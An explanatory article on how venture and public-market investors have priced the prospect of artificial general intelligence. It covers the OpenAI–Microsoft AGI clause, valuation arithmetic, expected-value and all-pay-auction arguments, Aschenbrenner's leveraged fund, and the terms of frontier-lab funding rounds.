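# Artificial general intelligence as an investment thesis: how venture and public-market investors have priced it

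## What investors buy when they bet on AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult across most cognitive work. Since about 2019, investors have put money into AI companies partly because one of them might build AGI. They invest in it indirectly, by buying shares in the laboratories that train the most capable models, in the companies that sell those laboratories chips and computing power, or in funds that own such shares. Some of these investments are venture capital stakes in young private companies, and others trade on public stock markets.

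In the spring of 2019, an interviewer asked Sam Altman, who ran the San Francisco lab OpenAI, how the company would make money. According to Merchant's history of AI business models for the AI Now Institute, Altman answered that OpenAI had never made any revenue and had no plans to. He said it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and Altman said he meant it.

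Investors now have more evidence because the labs sell products. A share price therefore reflects both a business that already earns revenue from AI and a chance at whatever AGI would earn. Mocle (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, called AGI an investment pitch and said the spending assumes that generative AI products will turn a profit, and that more infrastructure will yield better products and eventually AGI. Her doubt about profit has held up better than her case against the infrastructure assumption, which relied on a claim that progress from added computing power had levelled off. The models of 2026 have made that claim out of date.

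### AGI as a term in a contract

The vagueness of AGI's definition, harmless for most purposes, mattered to OpenAI and Microsoft because the terms of their deal depended on it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it only technology that fell short of that definition. Microsoft was therefore buying exclusive rights that would return to OpenAI if OpenAI built AGI.

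The charter gives no test that a court or an accountant could apply. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts to supply one. In December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, this profit test supplemented the charter's definition. OpenAI was then losing money and expected no annual profit before 2029.

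This is an odd definition of intelligence, but it sensibly protected investors, because OpenAI could not declare AGI and walk away until its systems could at least pay the early backers in full. The wording still left room for dispute, since a system can have the "ability" to generate $100 billion long before it has done so. Reuters, in *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, compared the clause with catastrophe bonds, which pay out after a hurricane or a flood. Disputes over vague triggers pushed that market towards measurable ones, such as the wind speed at a named place, but AGI has no comparable measure. OpenAI was passing about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, so about $2 billion of every $10 billion in sales depended on whether AGI had arrived.

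Over the next year and a half, the companies removed AGI from their agreement. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced terms under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights and revenue share would last until the panel did so, but its licence to OpenAI's models would run to 2032 and cover models built after AGI. The latest published terms date from 27 April 2026, when the companies amended the deal again. Microsoft keeps its licence to 2032 but loses exclusivity, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The rate stays at 20%, up to an undisclosed total cap, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. Willison interprets the phrase about technology progress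 as the end of the AGI clause, and no other reading seems plausible.

In another deal, AGI may for a while have been a trigger for payment. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that a large Amazon investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. By the end of July 2026, Amazon had paid its full $50 billion for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. OpenAI was still private. If the condition was ever firm, the two companies must have met, waived or rewritten it.

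### What executives mean by it

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said more than once that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would be before an AI system could start, grow and run a technology company worth $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Keegan's *Jensen Huang*. TechSpot reported his caveat that Fridman had said a billion, but "you didn't say forever", so a company that reached that value and then collapsed would count. In August Huang said that AGI is here for anyone who does not insist on the definition, and that useful, paying work matters more, according to PCWPlus' *Jensen Huang szerint már itt van az AGI*.

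Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, declared again on 6 September that AGI had arrived, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. The AI critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang, whose company sells the chips, had a financial reason to say so.

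Other tests for AGI demand much more than Huang's. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has dismissed declarations of AGI as benchmark hacking and said he would look instead for the world economy growing at 10% a year. That would mean more than $10 trillion of extra output in a single year, whereas Huang's test requires only one briefly valuable company. Researchers often use a well-educated adult as the standard. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, describes how Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage turned that standard into ten tasks, including writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that the models are astounding but that AGI by this standard had "absolutely" not arrived. In his own trial, an AI moved his music playlists between two services but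 needed three hours of supervision. The trial used an older model than Astra, so it is weak evidence about Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, found no agreed definition of AGI and noted recent research papers that propose new ways to measure it and conclude that nobody has reached it.

Huang's September post about AGI had little clear effect on share prices. On the first trading day after it, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose 15% and the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank rose 2%. Roytburg inferred that investors either did not believe Huang or had already priced AGI in. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, attributed the gains to the companies' heavy dependence on OpenAI, which he said had just regained the technical lead. One day's trading cannot settle which explanation is right, but only Luria's explains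 why some AI shares rose while Nvidia fell.

### The arithmetic of a price

Investors price a company by the cash they expect from it, and cash that arrives later is worth less today. The discount rate is the yearly return they use to convert future cash into present value. At a discount rate r, a payment F due in t years has a present value of F / (1 + r)^t, and a company's value is the sum of these present values over all future years. At a discount rate of 10%, a single $100 billion profit ten years from now is worth about $39 billion today. At 20%, a rate more suited to a risky venture, it is worth about $16 billion. If the profit arrives in five years instead, its present value at 10% rises to about $62 billion. A change in when investors expect AGI to arrive can therefore affect a valuation as much as a change in how much they expect it to earn.

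Private companies have no daily share price, so investors quote the price from the latest funding round. Suppose a company with 90 million shares raises $200 million by selling 10 million new ones at $20 each. Its post-money valuation is $20 times all 100 million shares, or $2 billion, although nobody has paid $20 for the other 90 million. Investors can also calculate a company's valuation from the value of one stake. In October 2025, OpenAI valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company.

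If that $2 billion company takes in $100 million a year, its revenue multiple is 20. Fast-growing companies often quote annualised revenue, which is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a year. If the same company took in $10 million last month, it would report $120 million, and its multiple would drop to about 17 without any change in the business. Merchant puts OpenAI's 2024 valuation at $157 billion and its projected annualised revenue for that year at $3.4 billion, which gives a multiple of about 46. The multiple ignores costs, a serious omission for a company that needs more computing power with each new user.

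Three more terms cover those costs. Suppose the same company spends $70 million in cash on salaries, electricity and other running costs, leaving $30 million from its operations before tax and interest. It also buys $60 million of chips. That purchase is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last for years. Accountants spread the cost over the chips' assumed life as depreciation. If the company assumes five years, it books $12 million of depreciation each year and reports a profit of $18 million. Its free cash flow, the cash from operations minus capex, is minus $30 million, so despite the profit it needs to find $30 million from savings, lenders or new shareholders. If it had assumed three years, depreciation would be $20 million and profit $10 million, but free cash flow would be the same.

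### Who sells what to whom

The companies an investor can choose from form a chain of suppliers and customers, with a set of holding companies and funds alongside.

| Layer | Examples | What they sell | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | Nvidia | AI processors | Hyperscalers, specialised data-centre companies, labs |
| Hyperscalers (companies that run very large data centres) | Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Oracle | Rented computing power; software and advertising that use AI | Labs, other businesses, consumers |
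| Specialised data-centre companies | CoreWeave | Rented computing power on AI chips | Labs and hyperscalers |
| Frontier labs (trainers of the most capable general models) | OpenAI, Anthropic | Subscriptions and metered access to models | Consumers, businesses, software developers |
| Funds and conglomerates | SoftBank, venture funds | Nothing in the chain; they hold stakes in it | Their own investors, who supply capital |

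Of every $100 that a customer pays OpenAI, about $20 goes to Microsoft as its revenue share, until those payments reach their cap. Much of the rest goes on computing power from Microsoft or other suppliers, and these suppliers spend heavily on chips. Some of that money reaches Nvidia, along with money from everyone else building data centres. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it reported in late August 2026 was $96 billion, more than double that of a year earlier.

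A chipmaker earns money whichever lab wins, as long as someone keeps building AI, but a shareholder in a lab needs that lab to stay near the front and keep some of the gains. Halperin worries that competition could leave OpenAI and Anthropic "kind of like Uber and Lyft", with real earnings but far smaller profits than Google or Apple. Shareholders in the company that builds AGI could therefore earn less than they hoped, even if AGI arrives on schedule.

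The layers also overlap. Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, sells it computing capacity and licenses its technology, and since October 2025 it has been free to pursue AGI on its own. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of the total and more than Microsoft made from Xbox. Someone who buys Microsoft shares for their steadiness is therefore relying on OpenAI's ability to pay its bills. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Amazon agreed to invest its $50 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy 2 gigawatts of capacity (data-centre capacity is measured by electricity use) on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. In early 2025, by Mocle's account, CoreWeave drew 60% of its revenue from Microsoft, while Nvidia both owned a stake in CoreWeave and rented back its own chips from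 it.

Investors can own part of a private lab indirectly, through SoftBank or venture funds. SoftBank's share price also reflects its other holdings and its debts, so it tracks OpenAI only loosely.

### From 2019 to the listings of 2026

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion that July. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, gave OpenAI a product that sold. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023, but the companies ended that exclusivity in January 2025. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts this as one of at least three revisions in sixteen months. Over the course of the partnership, Microsoft's investment reached $13 billion. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose that can issue ordinary shares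 (Nolan, 2025). The companies removed the AGI clause in April 2026. Early in June, according to *OpenAI files confidentially for IPO as AI rivals race to list* (Dina, 2026), Anthropic filed to list its shares at a valuation of $965 billion, OpenAI filed confidentially, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, prepared to begin trading on 11 June. By September Altman had ruled out a listing for OpenAI that year, and The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks about raising private money instead, at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more.

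## The argument that a small chance of AGI justifies a high price

An investor can pay a very high price for a lab without believing it will probably build AGI. The usual justification is expected value, which is the sum of all possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. If one payoff is large enough, even a small chance of it can justify the price.

The payoff could be that large because AGI would do work that people now do for pay. In a November 2026 letter to his investors, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a hedge fund, put the world's white-collar pay at about $30 trillion a year, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026). A company that made a twelfth of that in profit would earn $2.5 trillion a year and, valued at 20 times its profit, would be worth $50 trillion.

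Venture investors are used to most of the young companies in a fund returning little or nothing, with one or two successes making up for the rest. A shareholder who has not borrowed to invest can lose no more than the purchase price, while the possible gain has no limit.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab has a 3% chance of building AGI and being worth $50 trillion in ten years, and a 97% chance of being worth $100 billion. Its expected value in ten years is 0.03 × $50 trillion + 0.97 × $100 billion, or about $1.6 trillion. Discounted at 15% a year, that is about $395 billion today. Without the AGI outcome, the lab would be worth about $25 billion today, so the 3% chance accounts for nearly all of the price.

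| Change to the example | Value of today's shares |
|---|---|
| None | $395 billion |
| 1.5% chance instead of 3% | $210 billion |
| Fifteen years instead of ten | $196 billion |
| 10% more shares every year | $152 billion |
| No chance of AGI | $25 billion |

Each percentage point of probability is worth about $123 billion. There are no past cases of AGI to help investors tell a 3% chance from a 1.5% chance, so two careful buyers could disagree by $185 billion about the value of the same company.

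The 3% is also much smaller than the chance of AGI. A buyer might reach it by assuming a 50% chance that someone builds AGI within ten years, a 25% chance that this lab wins, a 50% chance that the winner keeps enough of the gains, and a 50% chance that shareholders collect them. These multiply to about 3%. A buyer who puts the chance of AGI at 10% and accepts the other three figures gets 0.6%, and a value of about $100 billion.

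Dilution lowers the value further. Labs pay for computing power partly by selling new shares, which reduces the fraction of the lab that each existing share represents. If the lab issued 10% more shares every year, 100 shares would become about 259 after ten years, and a 1% stake would shrink to 0.39%. The $50 trillion already includes the value of whatever the new money bought, so today's shares would be worth $152 billion. A buyer who overlooked dilution and paid $395 billion would have an expected return of 4.5% a year instead of 15%.

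### Why rivals can rationally overspend

Labs sell those new shares because their rivals are spending too. Economists model such contests as all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins. A losing lab cannot recover the money it spent on training.

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each must choose its spending without knowing the other's. If one lab were sure to spend $40 billion, the other could spend $41 billion and win. If one were sure to spend the full $100 billion, the other should stay out, and the first would have spent far more than it needed to. Because a rival can take advantage of any predictable choice, in equilibrium, where neither lab can do better by changing its plan, each picks an amount at random between zero and $100 billion. A lab that spends *b* billion dollars outspends its rival with probability *b*/100,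 so its expected winnings equal what it spent.

The two labs spend an average of $50 billion each, so their combined spending averages $100 billion, the full value of the prize. Half the time they spend more than the prize is worth. With more labs, each spends less on average, but the expected total stays at $100 billion. Their investors as a group therefore expect to earn nothing, even though no lab has made a mistake.

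Labs that lose the real contest fare better than losing bidders in the auction, because they can still sell products to their customers. A lab with a technical lead or cheaper chips can also expect a profit. But the worked example depends on the winner being worth $50 trillion, and the auction fits best when one company captures nearly all the value.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that investors who fear a single winner can protect themselves by holding shares in all the plausible contenders. They then cannot miss the winner, but they also pay for shares in every loser. This does not spread their risk as owning dozens of unrelated startups would, because all the labs disappoint together if AGI fails to arrive. The suppliers of chips, power and data centres are better placed because they receive the money the labs spend.

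### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Aschenbrenner built his fund largely around those suppliers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, which he disputes. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay of about 165 pages. According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), he argued that the labs would have systems able to automate most cognitive work by around 2027, because more computing power and data predictably improve models. He thought those systems could plausibly improve themselves into superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, between 2028 and 2030. He expected the bottleneck to be physical rather than algorithmic.

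Much of Aschenbrenner's essay has held up well. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article that credits him with foreseeing AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the US defence budget, trouble for traditional software firms, and models that outperform people with PhDs at intellectual tasks. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades eight of his main predictions against evidence from mid-2026. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

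Aschenbrenner had no investment experience when he started the hedge fund Situational Awareness in 2024. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount, a 23-year-old’s $1.5 billion hedge fund* (2025) described the fund as a financial expression of faith in AGI. *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (Goldman, March 2026) reported that it was betting on power companies and Bitcoin miners. The fund also held the data-centre companies CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory-chip maker Micron, according to The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion*. Against these holdings, it shorted software companies such as Salesforce and Intuit, borrowing their shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

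The fund gained 439% in the first half of 2026, and then almost collapsed. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that some banks had offered to lend it four to five times its capital. In the second half of July, most of its AI shares fell by more than 30%, while the software shares it had sold short rose by about as much. The banks demanded more collateral, and Aschenbrenner had to sell most of the public portfolio at a discount to Citadel, Ken Griffin's hedge fund. The Free Press puts the loss at roughly $35 billion, whereas CTech, citing Reuters, describes a public portfolio of about $16 billion that lost 67%, or under $11 billion. Some totals may include positions bought with borrowed money.

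The expected-value argument assumes that an investor can lose only the stake, which is no longer true when the investor borrows. A fund that borrows $100, adds it to $100 of its own and puts it all into shares loses 60% of its capital if those shares fall 30%. Its lenders may then force it to sell, even if the shares later recover. Short selling is riskier still, because a share price can rise without limit. Aschenbrenner could be right about AGI and still lose the money before it arrived. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* draws this distinction in its title.

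Cliff Asness, who runs the investment firm AQR, told The Free Press, "You never go full Kelly." According to the article, the phrase is used on Wall Street to mean chasing the highest return with no regard for losses. It comes from a formula that the physicist John Kelly published in 1956 for choosing how much to stake on a favourable bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. Under this formula, the right stake on a long-odds bet is small, so the argument can justify a high price without justifying a large position. At a price of $395 billion, the lab in the worked example would return about 127 times the stake 3% of the time and lose three-quarters of it the other 97%. If the alternative were cash that earned no interest, an investor following Kelly's formula would put only about 3% of their wealth into the lab.

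Aschenbrenner's latest results, given in the letter of 24 November, were a third-quarter loss of 65% after fees and a gain of 88.5% for the year to September (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). By those figures, $100 invested at the start of January grew to $539 by the end of June and fell to about $189 by the end of September. Someone who invested $100 at the end of June had $35 left three months later. The Decoder reported that, days before the sale to Citadel, Aschenbrenner had announced the 439% gain and asked investors for more money.

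The fund has since stopped borrowing and suspended short selling. Its disclosed holdings were worth $1.58 billion on 30 September, according to 晓静's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026). That was 92% less than three months earlier, but Beren's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (2026) warned that the filing omits as much as it shows. Such filings leave out short positions, stakes in private companies and most shares listed abroad. According to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, the fund had rebuilt a substantial portfolio of AI-related shares and options before prices fell in October. The published results end before that fall.

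The fund's investment in Anthropic came closer to the original argument. The fund bought its stake in early 2025, and the stake has since risen about 14.8-fold, 凤凰网 reported. The stake had no daily market price in July, and the sale to Citadel let the fund keep all its private companies. Even so, Aschenbrenner had begun negotiating to sell part of the stake, then worth $5 billion, to raise cash. After Anthropic listed its shares, the portfolio was about 70% public and 30% private, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

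Aschenbrenner has not softened his forecasts despite the losses. He expects Claude, Anthropic's model, to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November, with full superintelligence in 2028. He has some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. According to 晓静, the evaluator METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But faster progress alone does not establish when superintelligence will arrive. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that he assumed the curve behind the Claude forecast rather than fitting it to data.

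### Who keeps the gains

Even if he is right about the date, competition could pass most of the gains to customers, as in Halperin's comparison with Uber and Lyft. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers.

At that rate, a lab could earn $2.5 trillion a year only if AGI brought benefits of about $114 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy today. If competition left the winner worth $5 trillion instead of $50 trillion, the lab in the worked example would be worth $61 billion today instead of $395 billion.

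Defenders can answer that Nordhaus's average covers all kinds of innovations, including many that rivals could copy cheaply, whereas few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Aschenbrenner compares the labs to makers of jet engines and expects them to hold the pricing power. According to figures in his letter, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, despite strong competition throughout. This growth shows demand, but not how much Anthropic can keep after paying for computing power.

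He also predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue will pass $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would require it to grow about sevenfold in roughly a year. The companies could reach that total without AI replacing most office workers, because it equals about 3% of the world's white-collar pay, or 50,000 corporate customers spending $20 million each. Professional investors generally expect Anthropic to reach $120 billion to $200 billion by then, according to 凤凰网.

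Open-weight models add to the competitive pressure. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them without paying the original lab. A free model that is a few months behind the best ones limits what a lab can charge for anything except its newest abilities. Mocle argued in 2025 that generative AI was essentially a commodity, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose cheap reasoning model rivalled the leading American ones and set off a $1 trillion fall in share prices. Aschenbrenner had expected open models to fade, and *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* counts this as his clearest mistake.

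A lab with a lead can still charge for it, because customers with difficult or costly work have reason to pay for the best model available. Anthropic's revenue grew while open models were available. If AI speeds up AI research, as Aschenbrenner expects, a lead of a few months could also grow until rivals cannot catch up. Until then, the leader has to keep outspending its rivals to keep its prices up, which uses some of the revenue.

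### What governments might take

Governments would also tax a successful lab. If they took half of the $50 trillion payoff, the value in the worked example would fall to about $209 billion, almost the same as if the chance of AGI had halved.

Governments could take much more by nationalising AGI companies. Bostrom thinks these companies may be more vulnerable to nationalisation than defence contractors, which protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in important political districts. An AGI company would employ few people for its size, and voters might blame it for mass unemployment while it earned enormous profits. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner expected the US government to absorb the frontier labs into a national project by 2027 or 2028. Investors in the labs would then depend on the government for generous compensation. Aschenbrenner's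 essay therefore makes a better case for owning the labs' suppliers than for owning the labs, since a state project would still need chips and electricity.

Bostrom's answer is to spread ownership widely. One or more AGI companies, working under government regulation, would sell shares to individuals, pension funds and governments around the world, including those of rival powers. The wider the ownership, the more people with influence would have a reason to oppose a seizure. The companies could also place data centres in several countries, and the US government could promise in law or by treaty not to nationalise them or single them out for punitive taxes. In one version, each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would shut down unless enough of those countries kept sending approval.

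Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than an American national project, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere. Poor people could buy few shares themselves, so he suggests that governments and charities buy some on their behalf. The proposal would discourage expropriation but could not rule it out. A state that believed its survival depended on controlling AGI might break a treaty, and foreign shareholders would have few ways to stop it.

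### When shares may be worth little

In the operating agreement of its for-profit arm, OpenAI advised early investors to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it may be difficult to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". The terms also capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money, less than the 127-fold gain in the worked example. OpenAI has since replaced those capped interests with ordinary shares.

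AGI might lead to a catastrophe in which nobody collects anything. If that happened in a third of the cases where the example's lab succeeds, the lab's value today would fall to about $271 billion. Defenders reply that bonds and gold would be just as worthless after human extinction, so the possibility gives no reason to prefer them to shares. They are right about that, but extinction risk is still a reason to spend money now instead of investing it. Their reply also fails for lesser disasters. Halperin told Roytburg that fear of existential or cybersecurity risks could drive investors out of shares and into government bonds and gold.

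Abundance could also make a large shareholding pointless. Bostrom imagines that AGI opens up the resources of space and one investor ends up with 1,000 galaxies. If that investor gave away one galaxy, everyone alive could have ten solar systems without ever having bought a share. An expected-value calculation weights every dollar equally, but an extra trillion dollars would add almost nothing to the life of someone who already had ten solar systems.

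Bostrom gives several reasons to want shares anyway. The bonanza may not come, nobody knows how generous its winners would be, and some people want to have more than others, which abundance cannot satisfy. Shares could also matter a great deal in a less extreme future, where AI has lowered wages but people still pay rent. An investor who depends on a salary might then need the money more than the worked example assumes, so some people buy AI shares as insurance against AGI.

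## How venture rounds price the frontier labs

A private lab's price comes from an occasional negotiation with a few investors over a small batch of new shares. The expected-value argument affects the price only through what those investors will pay.

### From an offer to a headline value

A company may tell investors how much it wants to raise and at what valuation, or an investor may approach it with an offer. One or two lead investors then negotiate the price and terms, and the others mostly accept them or stay out. The company can collect the money in several closings, so it may receive part of a round while it is still looking for the rest.

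Investors and the company usually negotiate the pre-money valuation, the value they put on the existing shares. Adding the new money gives the post-money valuation. OpenAI's round of early 2026 valued its existing shares at $730 billion, and by March it had raised $122 billion, for a post-money valuation of $852 billion. The new investors therefore bought about 14% of the company. News reports quote either figure, sometimes misleadingly. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) compared a possible $1.5 trillion with the $730 billion and called it roughly a doubling. Someone who bought in March would have gained 76%, because the gain should be measured from $852 billion.

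Venture investors nearly always buy preferred shares. These carry a liquidation preference, which is a right to a fixed sum, usually the purchase price, before ordinary shareholders get anything from a sale of the company. Investors can also convert them into ordinary shares when those are worth more. In the first section's example, new investors paid $200 million for a tenth of a $2 billion company. If a buyer acquires that company for $500 million, a tenth would be $50 million, so the investors claim their $200 million instead and leave $300 million for everyone else. If the buyer pays $5 billion, they convert and collect $500 million.

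The headline value of $2 billion assumes that the other 90 million shares are also worth $20 each, although they may have no such protection. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured how much difference this makes for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They collected each company's legal terms, treated the preferences and guarantees as financial options, and worked back from the price of the newest shares to the company value that would justify it. They could then value every other class of share.

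Gornall and Strebulaev found that the headline valuations of 135 companies averaged 48% above fair value, and 14 were more than double it. Ordinary shares, which founders and employees usually hold, were overvalued by 56%. At fair value, 65 of the companies were no longer unicorns. Some companies had given recent investors very generous terms: 15% had guaranteed them a return if the company listed, 24% had let them veto a listing below a set price, and 30% had put them ahead of all other shareholders.

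The payments company Square is the clearest case in Gornall and Strebulaev's 2017 working paper. In October 2014 it raised $150 million by selling preferred shares at $15.46 each. Multiplied by 388 million shares and options, that price gave a valuation of $6 billion. But Square had promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share if it listed. When it listed a year later at $9, the buyers received enough extra shares to make up the difference, so they gained 20% even though the share price had fallen by 42%. Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value after the 2014 round at $2.2 billion. They also found that SpaceX raised its headline valuation by 36% in August 2008, after several failed launches, by promising new investors twice their money back. They estimate that its fair value had fallen by 67%.

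The gap found in this study depends on each company's terms, and the labs have published few of theirs, so it would be wrong to cut every lab's valuation by a third. A plain liquidation preference also matters less for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, because hardly anyone could afford to buy it. Its investors are more likely to exit through a listing, when preferred shares usually convert to ordinary ones. For OpenAI, the term to look for is therefore a guaranteed listing price like Square's.

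### Capped returns, cloud contracts and conditional money

OpenAI's early investors bought stakes with capped returns rather than ordinary preferred shares. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

A cap limits the payoff only in the best outcomes, which make up nearly all the value of a bet on AGI. In the previous section's worked example, a cap of 100 times would cut the value of the buyer's claim by about 20%, and a cap of ten times would cut it by about 87%.

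As the sums grew, investors made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could take it back or renegotiate if OpenAI did not do so within two years. In March 2025, SoftBank kept the right to cut its part of a $40 billion round if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. The nonprofit gave up its claim to everything above the caps in exchange for about 26% of the company.

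Some of the labs' largest investors also sell them computing power. When Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud business, GeekWire reported. At a hypothetical 30% margin, Amazon would earn $30 billion on the extra $100 billion, more than half its investment, whatever happened to the shares. Amazon could therefore pay more for the shares than a pension fund could, so a pension fund would be unwise to treat Amazon's price as a neutral estimate of their value.

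*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that cloud companies set the valuations of labs they invest in, that the labs then spend the money on those companies' services, and that later investors treat each inflated price as a floor. Its main example is Amazon's $8 billion investment in Anthropic. By February 2026 Amazon reported the stake at $60.6 billion, a value that relied on its own estimates. The conflict of interest is real, but later prices do not support the charge of inflation. In November 2026 public investors, who had no cloud contracts to gain, bought Anthropic's shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, about four times its February valuation.

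The Information's *Amazon’s $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI* reported that Amazon's money could depend on an initial public offering (IPO) or on AGI. Amazon itself said only that it would invest $15 billion first and $35 billion more "when certain conditions are met". The securities filings that GeekWire examined confirm that an IPO would oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares. Reaching a certain milestone would also oblige it to, but the companies redacted the definition, so the filings don't show whether that milestone is AGI.

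The Verge and others guessed that the hidden milestone was AGI, but that remains unconfirmed. Altman seemed to dismiss it on the day of the announcement, telling CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." Taken literally, his statement rules out a deal that ends when AGI is reached, as Microsoft's exclusive rights were once set to, but not a payment triggered by AGI.

Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, but this does not show that it was obliged to. The filings allowed Amazon to buy the remaining shares whenever it liked, so it may simply have chosen to. OpenAI's confidential application to list, made in June, could not have forced the payment by itself, because Amazon's deadline would not fall until five business days after a public filing.

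Conditions like these affect how much a round's announced total means. The $110 billion OpenAI announced in February included a $35 billion commitment from Amazon that could have expired unused at the end of 2028. Until a trigger required it to invest, Amazon could also wait to see how OpenAI fared and still pay February's price. At OpenAI's November price, shares that cost Amazon $35 billion were worth about $51 billion.

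### What drove the valuations up

A lab's price can rise only if its revenue or its revenue multiple rises. The table uses the annualised revenue figure closest to each round. For OpenAI's two March rounds, the figures come from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, and date from the previous December, which makes those multiples slightly too high. Anthropic's revenue for September 2025 and February 2026 comes from its own funding announcements, and its valuations up to February 2026 come from Grogan. 凤凰网's *OpenAI拟融资至多300亿美元，投前估值1.25万亿美元* (2026) gives the terms of its May round.

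| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2023 | $10 billion | $29 billion | Negligible | Not meaningful |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | $3.4 billion | 46 |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | $6 billion | 50 |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $20 billion | 43 |
| OpenAI, November 2026 (first closing) | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion | 25 |
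| Anthropic, September 2023 | $4 billion pledged | $15 billion | $0.1 billion | 150 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | $1 billion | 62 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | $5 billion | 37 |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | — | — |

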